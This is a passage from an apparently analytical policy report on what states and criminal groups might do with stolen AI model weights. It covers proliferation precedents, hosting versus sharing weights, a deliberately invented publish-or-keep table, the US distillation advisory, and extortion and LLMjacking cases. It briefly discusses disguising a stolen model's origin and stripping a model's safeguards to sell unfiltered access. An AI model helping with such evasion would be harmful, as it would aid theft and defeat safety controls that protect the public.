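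China also sent technicians, who stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was fully working. Kroenig thinks Pakistan would have had great difficulty developing its type of weapon without the Chinese design. By his account, Pakistan probably assembled its first bomb in 1990, and it tested one in 1998.

Pakistan's other main source was a theft. While working in the Netherlands, the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan learned about the Dutch programme for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and he stole the information for Pakistan. Khan, who was at the centre of Pakistan's programme, built an international network of suppliers to equip it. Pakistan put the stolen technology to use, and a decade or so later Khan was offering to sell the same kind of machine to other countries through the network.

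Khan's network offered Iran 2,000 centrifuges in 1987, but Iran bought only a few. In 1989 one of Khan's associates tried to sell centrifuge designs to South Africa, which thought the price was too high. North Korea received designs, machines and parts. In the 1990s Libya, the biggest customer, bought a plant with 6,000 centrifuges, a factory for making more, and a weapon design.

That design is widely believed to be the one China had given Pakistan. If so, a design that China shared to hold back India ended up in North Africa, where it could not serve that purpose. None of the main accounts of the affair suggests that China agreed to the transfer.

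It is much less clear whether Pakistan's government agreed, and Wellerstein doubts that anyone will ever know for sure. Kroenig argues, in the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, that Khan had the support of senior Pakistani officials, who hoped to make trouble for the United States by helping its enemies. The government denies authorising him. According to Albright, the centrifuges for North Korea had some kind of official backing, but the sales to Libya and most of those to Iran did not. Albright also says profit was the main motive for most members of the network.

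This dispute hardly matters to China, the original donor. If Kroenig is right, China's client passed the technology on because of its own enemies. If Albright is right, the client couldn't control its own people. Either way, China had chosen its partner for a sensible reason and still had no say in where the technology went next. A state thinking of sharing a stolen model should expect the same two problems, and choosing a partner that shares its enemies won't solve either of them.

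Kroenig remarks that much of the history of the bomb can be seen as a chain of such gifts. The Soviet Union helped China from the 1950s, China helped Pakistan from 1981, and Pakistani technology was on offer to Iran by 1987. The chain took about 30 years, and each recipient needed years to master the technology before it could pass on much of it, which makes the comparison with weights less apt.

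### Why a file is easier to pass on

A design on paper is only a small part of a nuclear weapons programme. The metal cylinders in a centrifuge spin at about 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers often can't stop them from crashing. Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991 and failed repeatedly. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and can't easily write down, so Chinese technicians had to stay on in Pakistan.

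Running a stolen model also requires skill, but much less of it, and many engineers around the world already run large open-weight models. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, notes that technologies such as AI could spread more easily because they are digital and have both civilian and military uses. The recipient gets a finished product but would still need enough chips to run it, which is a real limit for poorer clients.

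This makes sharing easier for the donor, so we might expect more of it, but it also makes sharing riskier. Albright thought that networks like Khan's were rare because they are hard to organise. Khan needed parts from companies, many of which didn't know what they were making. A dishonest official in a client state who wanted to sell a model would need only a copy of the file and a buyer. A client could also pass a model on in the same year it received it, whereas Pakistan didn't begin offering centrifuges abroad until 1987.

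A cautious donor might hand over last year's model, or a smaller one made by distillation, instead of the stolen model itself. The Soviet Union did something similar when it sent missiles and advisers but kept the bomb. This would satisfy an ally that only wanted a decent tool, but probably not one that wanted to be the donor's equal.

### Lending the model instead of giving it

The state that stole the weights would do better to keep them on its own computers and let the ally send requests over a network. It would then control access as the developer does with its customers, and could cut off the service after a quarrel. The ally would never have the file, so it couldn't pass it on or lose it to a third country, though it could still use distillation to make its own model.

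Hosting the model also gets the donor more in return than handing over the weights, because it can ask for something every year instead of asking once and then relying on gratitude. The donor will also learn what its allies are working on when they ask for help with a particular weapon or foreign network.

A state could gain most of the advantages described at the start of this section by hosting the model and giving allies access to it, without sharing the weights. An ally can offer chips or a base in exchange for access, and it can use a hosted model against a common enemy. Anyone who predicts that states will share the weights has to explain why they wouldn't provide hosted access instead.

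An ally might refuse to rely on a hosted model. China was in a comparable position in the late 1950s. Soviet officials kept reminding it that Soviet nuclear weapons already protected it, and Khrushchev declared in September 1958 that "Invaders of China are also invaders of the Soviet Union." Jersild writes that the Chinese were unconvinced. They wanted a bomb that nobody else could withhold, and the cancellation of the accord soon proved them right to worry. An army that expected to use a hosted model in wartime would have similar doubts, and it might also not want a foreign government to read its requests.

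Other countries have accepted this kind of protection. In most of the tests in Kroenig's companion article, countries with a defence pact with a nuclear power were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons themselves. A weak client with no other supplier would probably be glad to accept hosted access to a good model. An ally could insist on the weights themselves only if it had something the thief badly needed or could turn to another supplier.

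The other reason a state might share the weights, rather than host the model for its allies, is a shortage of chips. Hosting takes computing power that a government with few data centres may not be able to spare. China could probably host a stolen model for several friendly governments, but Russia might find it hard to run one even for its own agencies. Russia would most like to trade with a partner that has the chips to run the model itself, and that trade only works if Russia hands over the weights.

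## The view that a trailing state would publish them to erase a rival's lead

A government without the chips to run a stolen model well could also publish it. Publishing earns the thief no money and no favours from an ally, but it means the developer is no longer the only company that can sell the model. A state that has given up on catching its rival might want that more than the model itself.

### What a trailing state could gain

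A model is worth more to a holder that can run more copies of it. Suppose an American developer can run a million copies of its best model at once and the thief only ten thousand. The stolen model helps the thief's researchers somewhat, but the developer's researchers can use a hundred times as many copies, so private use leaves the thief about as far behind as before. If the thief publishes the weights, anyone with spare chips can run the model and compete with the developer, at no cost to the thief.

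Francis (2026), in Palladium magazine, sets out the commercial side of this argument, though about Chinese open-weight models rather than stolen ones. Research and training can account for more than half of a leading laboratory's computing costs. A company that downloads a free model pays only to serve it, so it can charge customers less. If enough customers leave, investors have less reason to fund the next American model, and the US military, which uses privately developed models, loses too. Francis writes that if China were a single rational actor, distilling American models and giving the results away would be "a brilliant tactic to kneecap a foreign industry". American laboratories seem to feel the pressure, as Lawfare cites a report that they or their allies have lobbied the Trump administration for a ban.

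Stolen weights would be more useful to a trailing state than a distilled model in one respect, because they are the original and not an imitation. But publishing them would probably do less damage to the developer's sales. An American bank can legally run a free Chinese model on its own servers, and Lohn (2026) notes in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that even major US companies use Chinese models this way. The same bank would hesitate to run a stolen model, and the developer's lawyers would soon contact any cloud company that offered one. The developer would lose most of the revenue in countries where American courts have little reach.

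The developer would also still have its staff, its chips and its next model. Banerjee assumes that a company whose unreleased model was stolen would respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief's service. Publishing the weights would therefore erase only the lead that one model gave the rival, which may start building another the same week. Every other trailing country would also benefit without taking any of the risk, so each has a reason to wait for another to publish.

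Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that stealing AI technology, including weights, would help China by lifting its industry and subverting American markets and influence. He did not predict that China would publish anything it stole, but his testimony supports the assumption that a thief might want to hurt the developer as well as use the model.

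### Publish or keep

The state's choice comes down to a comparison. It should publish when

> value of the lead erased > remaining value of secret use + cost of exposure + cost of arming its own enemies

The value of erasing the lead is what the trailing state gains when its rival loses control over who can run the model, including the effect of the rival's lost revenue.

An estimate of what secret use is still worth should count only the benefits that publication would destroy. A thief that publishes the weights keeps its own copy, so it can still use the model for translation or weapons design. It loses its head start over other countries and its private knowledge of software flaws.

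A state that publishes stolen weights risks exposing the theft, which could bring retaliation and end any access it still has to the developer's network. It would also give the model to hostile governments, terrorists and criminals, who could use it against the state. The rival it stole from adds little to this second danger, because the rival's government could already use the model.

All four amounts change as the model gets older. The value of the lead erased depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of the best one that people can legally download. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) puts the leading Chinese open models roughly six months behind the leading American ones, so for a model already on sale, most of this value would be gone in about half a year. A model that isn't on sale yet would stay ahead for longer, but publishing it can't take away sales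 because it has none. This value might therefore rise when the model goes on sale and start to fall some months later.

Secret use probably loses its value faster. When a developer releases a model that is good at finding software flaws, defenders use it to find and fix the same flaws the thief hoped to exploit. Defenders may get the model before the public does, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos.

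Arming enemies becomes less harmful for the same reason, and because those enemies can soon download an equally good model. Help with biological weapons is an exception, because a software update cannot protect a population from a new disease.

The damage from being exposed as the thief shrinks more slowly than the other deterrents to publishing the weights, because the theft is still incriminating two years later. But it can drop suddenly if the developer has found and closed the security hole and its government has already accused the thief in public, because the thief then has much less left to hide. A war between the two countries would have a similar effect.

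The following numbers are invented, but they show how the answer can change twice.

| | Stolen before release | On sale for a few months | Matched by open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the lead erased | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Remaining value of secret use | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Cost of exposure | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Cost of arming its own enemies | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Better choice | Keep (8 < 16) | Publish (7 > 6) | Keep (1 < 2) |

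With other numbers, the state would never want to publish, or would want to publish at once. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that a state that has guarded a file for six months will guard it indefinitely. A state that isn't sure whether to publish has some reason to wait, because publication can't be undone, but if it waits too long, there will be no lead left to erase.

### What the American agencies accuse Chinese companies of

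No state is publicly known to have published a rival's stolen weights. The closest current example is Chinese companies that, according to the US government, train their models on the outputs of American ones and then give away their own models' weights.

The main document is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. It alleges that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries, and saved money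 by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among their developers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, without copying its weights. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models further. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, mentions this project and notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. Lohn thinks it uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or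 economic espionage forbid distillation at all, whereas breaking into a company's computers and copying its weights is plainly a crime.

The Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. But the foreign ministry did not answer the allegations against particular companies, as Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Two days after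 the advisory, the companies were not publicly known to have answered them either.

An earlier accusation came in July, when Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, said Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable to build its model Kimi K3. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot team member Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days. The dates don't rule out distillation, because Fable had already been available for a time in June, before Anthropic withdrew it under a US government order, and a developer can add distilled examples in the last weeks of training. Still, the short gap makes it hard to believe that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable. Researchers cited in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also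 pointed to a lack of evidence.

The advisory also has a problem with dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The details therefore deserve some caution, though this doesn't refute the general accusation, which all three leading American developers have also made.

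If the accusation is broadly true, it suggests that Chinese companies are willing to take abilities from American models and give them to everyone, and that the government is willing to let them. But it also means that China has much less need to publish stolen weights. A distilled model carries a Chinese name, foreign companies can use it legally, and the government can defend it as normal practice. A published American model would also compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot for users.

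Publishing the weights would undercut American companies, and Chinese companies might also lose access to the answers from American models that they learn from. Francis suggests that the US government could respond to free competitors by paying for the best models itself and keeping them off the market, with only weakened versions for the public.

### Whether open release is Beijing's strategy

Chinese open-weight releases reveal more about the government's intentions if the government decided on them. On 17 July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai, "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Some people took this as proof of a national strategy.

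Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, thinks they read too much into one line. The phrase "open source and openness" dates back to a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed. In the same speech, Xi called for security and controllability, and ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government supports open models, gives equal weight to security, and hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

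The companies have good reasons of their own to publish. DeepSeek's first big release, in January 2025, brought it worldwide attention, which Webster notes start-ups need to attract investors and staff. Start-ups also lack the chips to serve many users while training their next model, so letting other people run the current one helps. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, kept the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 model to itself, probably for commercial reasons, then went back to publishing with Qwen 3.8, which looks like a change of business plan. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, compares the practice to the way American internet companies once won users.

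Jordan, who co-wrote *China's Mythos Moment* for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, doesn't see a coordinated plan to ruin the Western AI industry today, but thinks one may be emerging. Such a plan would cost the Chinese government far less than it has already spent on cars, solar panels and semiconductors. So the absence of a plan in July 2026 is not strong evidence about what Beijing would do in 2028.

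Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. The commerce ministry discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies in June and early July 2026. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, adds that officials discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology a national security offence. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed that companies should only have to register basic open-source tools, while the state would review more advanced technology and keep the most sensitive models from public release.

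In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but exporting the technology itself would require more oversight, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Within days, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that companies can carry on commercialising "as usual". But the draft would prohibit exports for generating malicious code and restrict those for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). According to the headline, Z.ai's latest weights became available at about the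 same time.

The evidence fits company strategy with government permission better than a government campaign. The government may not permit the release of a model as good at hacking as Mythos. In July, four ChinaTalk staff members estimated what would happen to the first such Chinese model, and none of them gave an unrestricted release more than a 45 percent chance. One of them, Jordan, thought there was a 65 percent chance that ministries and trusted companies would get it first. The reasoning was that the benefits of openness are spread thinly across the country, while the harm falls on a security establishment that doesn't want to share its hacking abilities.

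That reasoning applies even more strongly to stolen weights. A spy agency would probably hold them, and if the government published them, the agency would lose its secret tool and its access. The benefits would go mostly to other parts of the state, such as the trade and industry ministries.

Statements by China's intelligence chief partly support this view and partly count against it. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote an article in September 2026 warning that models such as Mythos make it much cheaper to attack Chinese infrastructure. In the same article, Chen criticised "closed-source ecosystems". A state could want American companies to lose their monopoly without wanting Mythos published online.

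Webster gives some reasons why the risk of arming enemies may be lower than it seems. A dangerous attacker needs skill, computing power and a motive as well as a model, and there may not be many who lack only the model. He also doubts that Beijing worries much about dissidents, because anyone using a model to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens would have to do it on platforms the state already watches.

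### The Democratic Party emails

States have published a rival's secrets before. In 2016 hackers stole emails, later published, from the US Democratic National Committee and the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. In July 2018 special counsel Robert Mueller charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers with the hacking. Russia denied involvement.

According to Mueller's indictment, the officers created a website called DCLeaks and an online character called Guccifer 2.0, who claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker. They also passed files to WikiLeaks, which published about 20,000 of the committee's emails on 22 July, three days before the party's convention. The campaign chairman's emails followed in October.

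The disguise did not fool specialists for long. The security firm CrowdStrike had blamed Russian intelligence the day before Guccifer 2.0 first appeared, and the US government did so publicly that October. But WikiLeaks and the newspapers still used the emails, and the US government imposed sanctions only after the election. A front can therefore be useful even when few experts believe it, as long as other people will use the material. People who download a powerful free model may care even less about who posted it.

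In other ways the emails are a poor guide. They were useful mainly for embarrassing people, so Russia lost little by giving up secret use of them, and publishing them gave its enemies no weapon. The case shows that a state will accept a serious risk of exposure to hurt a rival, but we can't infer from it whether the state would also accept a risk to its own computers.

### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016, a month after the first WikiLeaks release, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a set of hacking tools online. Former NSA employees recognised them as the agency's. The group offered to auction more but received hardly any bids. In April 2017 it published another set for free, including EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

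Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. Many observers suspected Russian intelligence, partly because the first release came just as Washington was deciding how to respond to the email thefts and looked like a warning. Others suspected someone inside the NSA. The FBI arrested a contractor that August who had taken home an enormous quantity of secret files, but prosecutors never accused him of giving any to the group, which kept posting while he was in jail. The releases are the best precedent for a state publishing a rival's dangerous tools if Russia was behind them, but not if they came from a disgruntled insider.

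On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. The attack disrupted British hospitals. Russia was among the countries hit hardest, and its interior ministry admitted that about 1,000 of its computers were infected. In China, WannaCry reached universities and interrupted electronic payments at petrol stations.

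NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, followed in June. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. Several Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. It also hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company.

If Russia was behind the Shadow Brokers, it either failed to foresee the damage at home or decided to accept it. A state could publish stolen weights for either reason. A government that is good at stealing may not be good at predicting what strangers will do with what it releases, and when it weighs whether to publish, the harm from arming its enemies is the hardest part to estimate.

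The episode also suggests a benefit of publication that the comparison leaves out. Before EternalBlue was published in April 2017, anyone who attacked with it would have drawn suspicion to the NSA or whoever had stolen it from the agency, but afterwards anyone could have been responsible. A state that published a stolen model could similarly let its army and companies use it without revealing that the state had been the thief.

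The victim of the theft may get some of the blame. Three days after WannaCry began, Vladimir Putin named American intelligence as the original source of the problem, and Microsoft criticised governments for stockpiling exploits. A developer that had built a dangerous model and failed to protect it could expect similar criticism.

The comparison has limits. EternalBlue exploited a particular flaw and stopped working on every computer that received Microsoft's fix, while no single fix would disable a published model. But a model can also help defenders and ordinary businesses, including the thief's own, whereas EternalBlue has hardly any peaceful use for the public.

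### The diplomatic cost

The usual objection to this view is that publishing would harm a known thief's diplomatic relations, as Banerjee expects. This matters most to a country that trades heavily with America and its allies. China sells a great deal to both, and was preparing for talks between Xi and Donald Trump on AI and other subjects when the distillation advisory appeared.

One reply is that the state could use a front, such as an invented hacker or a supposedly disgruntled employee. A leaker with no visible sponsor would be believable, since insiders do have access to weights. Even if the developer recognised its model, the developer's government would still have to show who took it, and nobody has publicly done that in the case of the Shadow Brokers.

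The state could also try to hide the model's origin by training it further, changing its behaviour, and having a domestic company release it as its own work. The dispute over distillation would help, because a suspicious resemblance to an American model would look like another case of distillation, which the state already defends as normal. The disguise would have to survive any hidden markers the developer had planted, and the company's engineers would have to keep the secret. A reputable, capable company would be taking a large risk for a model it might soon match by itself.

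The risks of publishing also vary by country. North Korea is already under heavy sanctions, has no AI companies whose products would suffer from a free American model, and has few internet-connected computers for its enemies to attack. It therefore has less to lose than China or Russia from exposure or from arming its enemies. But it would also gain less from erasing an American lead that it was never going to challenge. Its hackers usually steal for money, so it would probably look for a buyer first.

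## The view that criminal thieves would sell the weights or dump them

Hackers who steal for money often publish files that nobody will buy, and the usual forecast is that they would do the same with stolen weights. But some of the criminals who got closest to AI models in 2026 make money by renting out access to models while someone else pays for the computing.

### How data extortion works

Extortion gangs used to lock their victims' files and charge for the key. Many now only copy the files and threaten to publish them. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the change partly to better backups, which let companies restore locked files without paying. Thieves can also copy data faster than before, and a company may fear fines and class-action lawsuits more than a few days of downtime.

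A typical group copies the files, then names the victim on its own leak site and posts a few samples as proof of the theft. It demands payment by a deadline. If the victim doesn't pay, the group may offer the files for sale. If nobody buys them, it publishes them, often as a torrent, which people download from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down.

TeamPCP, a hacking group that became prominent in late 2025, sells stolen data without first demanding a ransom. In May 2026 it offered to sell code stolen from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store their work. "As always, this is not a ransom," it wrote, according to The Hacker News. The group promised to destroy its own copy after selling to one buyer, and to leak the code for free if it found no buyer.

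An offer like this still puts pressure on the victim. Anyone who only wants to read the code can wait for the free release. The company the code came from usually has the most reason to pay, because it needs to keep the code away from everyone else. When TeamPCP offered code from the French AI company Mistral in the same month, it openly invited Mistral to buy it, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Any buyer would have to take the group's word that it had deleted its copy.

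Publishing the files earns the group nothing directly, but it makes the next threat more believable. Victims would soon ignore a group that always let its deadlines pass without publishing. And once a file has failed to sell, the group loses very little by publishing it.

Hackers also gain status from a famous leak, which can help them recruit. After the source code of TeamPCP's self-spreading malware appeared online in May, the group offered $1,000 to whoever could use it for the largest attack, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported. TeamPCP described the contest as a recruiting opportunity.

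Thieves may publish what they can't sell more for status than to make their future threats credible. In its GitHub offer, TeamPCP said it would probably retire soon, so it would leak the code if nobody bought it. A group about to disband has no future threats to make credible, so it must have some other reason to publish.

### What happened to stolen source code

Source code is a fairly good stand-in for weights because it is secret, valuable to its owner and easy to copy. The table covers eight thefts of code or other company data. It includes cases where a deadline passed without a release, because a list of only famous leaks would make dumping look more common than it is.

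| Case | What the thieves took | Price or demand | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2022 (Lapsus$) | About 1TB claimed; Nvidia confirmed the loss of employee credentials and proprietary information | Remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining, then make its graphics drivers open source | 4 March 2022 | Partial release; no full release seems to have followed |
| Samsung, 2022 (Lapsus$) | About 190GB claimed; Samsung confirmed the loss of source code for Galaxy devices | None known | None known | Released |
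| Microsoft, 2022 (Lapsus$) | About 37GB of code, including parts of Bing and Cortana; Microsoft confirmed limited access through one account | None known | None known | Released |
| AstraZeneca, 2026 (Lapsus$) | Company data, claimed | Sale; price unclear | Unclear | Released for free after the sale failed |
| Cisco, 2026 (ShinyHunters) | More than 300 code repositories, according to press reports | Ransom; amount unclear | About 3 April 2026 | No visible release by 8 April |
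| Mercor, 2026 (Lapsus$) | Up to 4TB claimed; Mercor confirmed a breach but not its extent | Auction | Unclear | Samples released; final outcome unclear |
| Mistral, 2026 (TeamPCP) | About 450 repositories claimed; Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core code was safe | $25,000, one buyer | One week | Unclear |
| GitHub, 2026 (TeamPCP and Lapsus$) | About 3,800 repositories; GitHub found the number broadly consistent with its investigation | $50,000, then $95,000 | No date given | Torrent threatened; full release unconfirmed |

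Lapsus$, a loose group that included several teenagers, made the 2022 thefts famous. It seems to have released Samsung's and Microsoft's code without first trying to sell it, which suggests it wasn't only after money. It also boasted about the Microsoft break-in while the hackers were still at work. Microsoft said this helped it interrupt them partway through, so the group got less data because it wanted attention.

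The groups in the 2026 cases aren't independent of one another, so their behaviour that year is closer to one example than to five. In March, TeamPCP tampered with several widely used programming tools and collected passwords and digital keys from the companies that used them. Hartman (2026) reports in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that other groups, including Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters, then used these passwords and keys against particular victims.

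Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by TeamPCP's tampering (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$ then posted samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Mainstream reported that the group was trying to auction nearly 4TB of data, including 939GB of source code. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, Mercor had not confirmed a similar figure.

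Mercor was badly damaged even though no full release of the stolen data was confirmed. OpenAI and Anthropic started investigations, Meta suspended its work with the company, and a class-action lawsuit covered more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). If a few samples can do this much damage, an extortion group has less need to publish everything.

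The evidence for the Mistral offer was weaker. TeamPCP advertised about 5GB of code for training, adapting and running models. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* pointed out that the post included no samples. Mistral confirmed that hackers had got into a code management system and briefly contaminated some of the software packages it distributes. It said the affected data was not part of its core code and that its research systems were safe. An advisory quoted in TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* also mentions that a developer's device was affected. Nobody has publicly established whether the group sold the files, released them or did neither.

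GitHub confirmed that the hackers had copied internal repositories and said that their count was "directionally consistent" with its own findings. A spokesperson said in iTnews' *GitHub compromised, allegedly by TeamPCP* that some of these repositories contain customer information, such as excerpts from support conversations. The asking price rose from $50,000 to $95,000 when the group moved the sale from a hacking forum to the Lapsus$ site, according to CPO Magazine's *GitHub Hacker Claims Security Breach Involved About 4,000 Internal Repositories*.

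On 13 June, more than three weeks after the first threat to leak the code, Lapsus$ listed it again and threatened to release it as a torrent, according to Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included*. It is unclear whether the group did so. SOCRadar's *GITHUB INTERNAL* (2026), an automated tracker, gives the status as "Data Leaked", but that label doesn't prove that anyone can download the code, and the listing recorded in Security Arsenal's *GITHUB INTERNAL* (2026) still offered the code for sale. At the least, the group kept its threat open for weeks while it sought money.

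By 8 April, five days after ShinyHunters' deadline for Cisco, there had been no visible release. Hartman suggests that the group may have been struggling to make money from the theft or negotiating in private. Another partner of TeamPCP, CipherForce, had threatened to publish data from the sports-data company Sportradar around 10 April, but its leak sites were offline as the date approached. By August, a broker close to TeamPCP was selling data allegedly taken from Sportradar, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Stolen data may therefore still be in circulation after a deadline passes without a release.

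The table probably still overstates how often criminals publish what they steal. A company that pays quickly may never appear on a leak site, and a group that finds a private buyer has no reason to announce the sale. Only three of the eight cases ended in a clear release, and Nvidia's in a partial one, so publication looks common but far from certain.

### Extortionists and AI models

Criminals have begun to steal AI models as well as code. Google's security researchers described several extortion cases from the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers stole healthcare, technology and media firms' own models, along with code and prompts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). One group took a healthcare company's drug research and a proprietary model, and threatened to publish both unless the company paid.

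This is the closest known precedent for a criminal holding a frontier model to ransom, but its outcome is not public. The model involved may have been a small, specialised one that few strangers could use. Still, the case suggests that extortionists could use existing methods to threaten a developer with the release of its weights.

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It first said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models. On 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42, it said that the intruder had reached incomplete model weights in a limited number of accounts (David 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). This is a reason to be cautious about Mistral's early assurances, since a company may not know in the first few days what it has lost.

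It isn't clear whether the models were unfinished or the thieves got only parts of the files. Fireworks mainly runs open-weight models, so these were probably versions that customers had adapted, which would be less valuable to a thief than a frontier developer's secret model.

Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators attributed the early October breach at Fireworks to a well-known group that steals for money. Fireworks linked the activity to the resale of stolen access to AI models. On 24 October, after an attack on a cloud provider, an intruder got into Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program on them. Claims Journal reported that Fireworks had not said who was behind this second breach.

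The thieves, or people they supplied, quickly used some of what they could reach. On 7 October, one day after Fireworks noticed the first intrusion, someone read Uber's data on drivers using a supplier's credentials, which David traces to Fireworks. No sale or release of the model weights has come to light. The weights may have been worthless, but the case also fits a group that cares more about access than about files.

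### Renting out stolen access

This kind of theft is called LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs) such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A thief steals a key or login for a company's account with an AI provider and uses the models or lets others use them. The provider then bills the company.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, drew on incidents that Google's Mandiant unit investigated. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day and that some victims had lost $1 million by the time they shut the thieves out. In one case, thieves sent more than 500,000 requests to models in under eight hours.

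Google also found that some groups break into accounts, while others run gateways that combine many stolen keys into one service for paying customers. Because these resellers don't pay for computing, they can make a profit at almost any price. Sugue (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that one such service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models while a victim company was billed almost $1 million.

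Demand for resold AI access seems strong. Techzine reported that the average price of an AI account doubled in 2026, and that one campaign resold access for 40 to 60 percent less than the normal price. Unit 42 found that many buyers are just developers looking for cheap access. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a service called Poison Claude, whose operators accidentally revealed that it had nearly 900 active users.

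If 900 people each paid $60 a month, a reseller would take in $54,000 a month. This is a rough estimate because the number of customers and the price come from different services. Each month's income would be slightly more than TeamPCP's first asking price for a one-time sale of all the code stolen from GitHub.

A group with stolen weights could run the same sort of business, and in some ways a better one. A stolen key stops working when its owner notices and cancels it, but nobody can cancel a copy of the weights. The group could also remove the model's safeguards and charge extra for the unfiltered version.

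A group running stolen weights would have to find its own chips, which is difficult, whereas an LLMjacker's victim pays for the computing. The group might hijack other people's machines. SiliconANGLE mentions an attacker who used an exposed key in April to set up powerful machines at a victim's expense, and an alleged China-linked group suspected of running open-weight models inside hacked cloud accounts. But a very large model would need many such machines, and somebody would probably notice the bill.

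LLMjackers also get each new model as soon as customers can use it, while a group with stolen weights has to keep selling the old one. So LLMjacking shows that some criminals like to rent out AI, but it also gives them less reason to steal weights. They would gain most from stealing an unreleased model or one that the developer kept behind strict filters.

### What the price of code says about the price of weights

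TeamPCP asked very little for code from companies worth billions of dollars, but this is weak evidence that a stolen frontier model would also be cheap. The prices in the table are asking prices, and no sale at any of them is publicly known. The GitHub price nearly doubled when the offer moved to another website, but that doesn't show that anyone had bid more.

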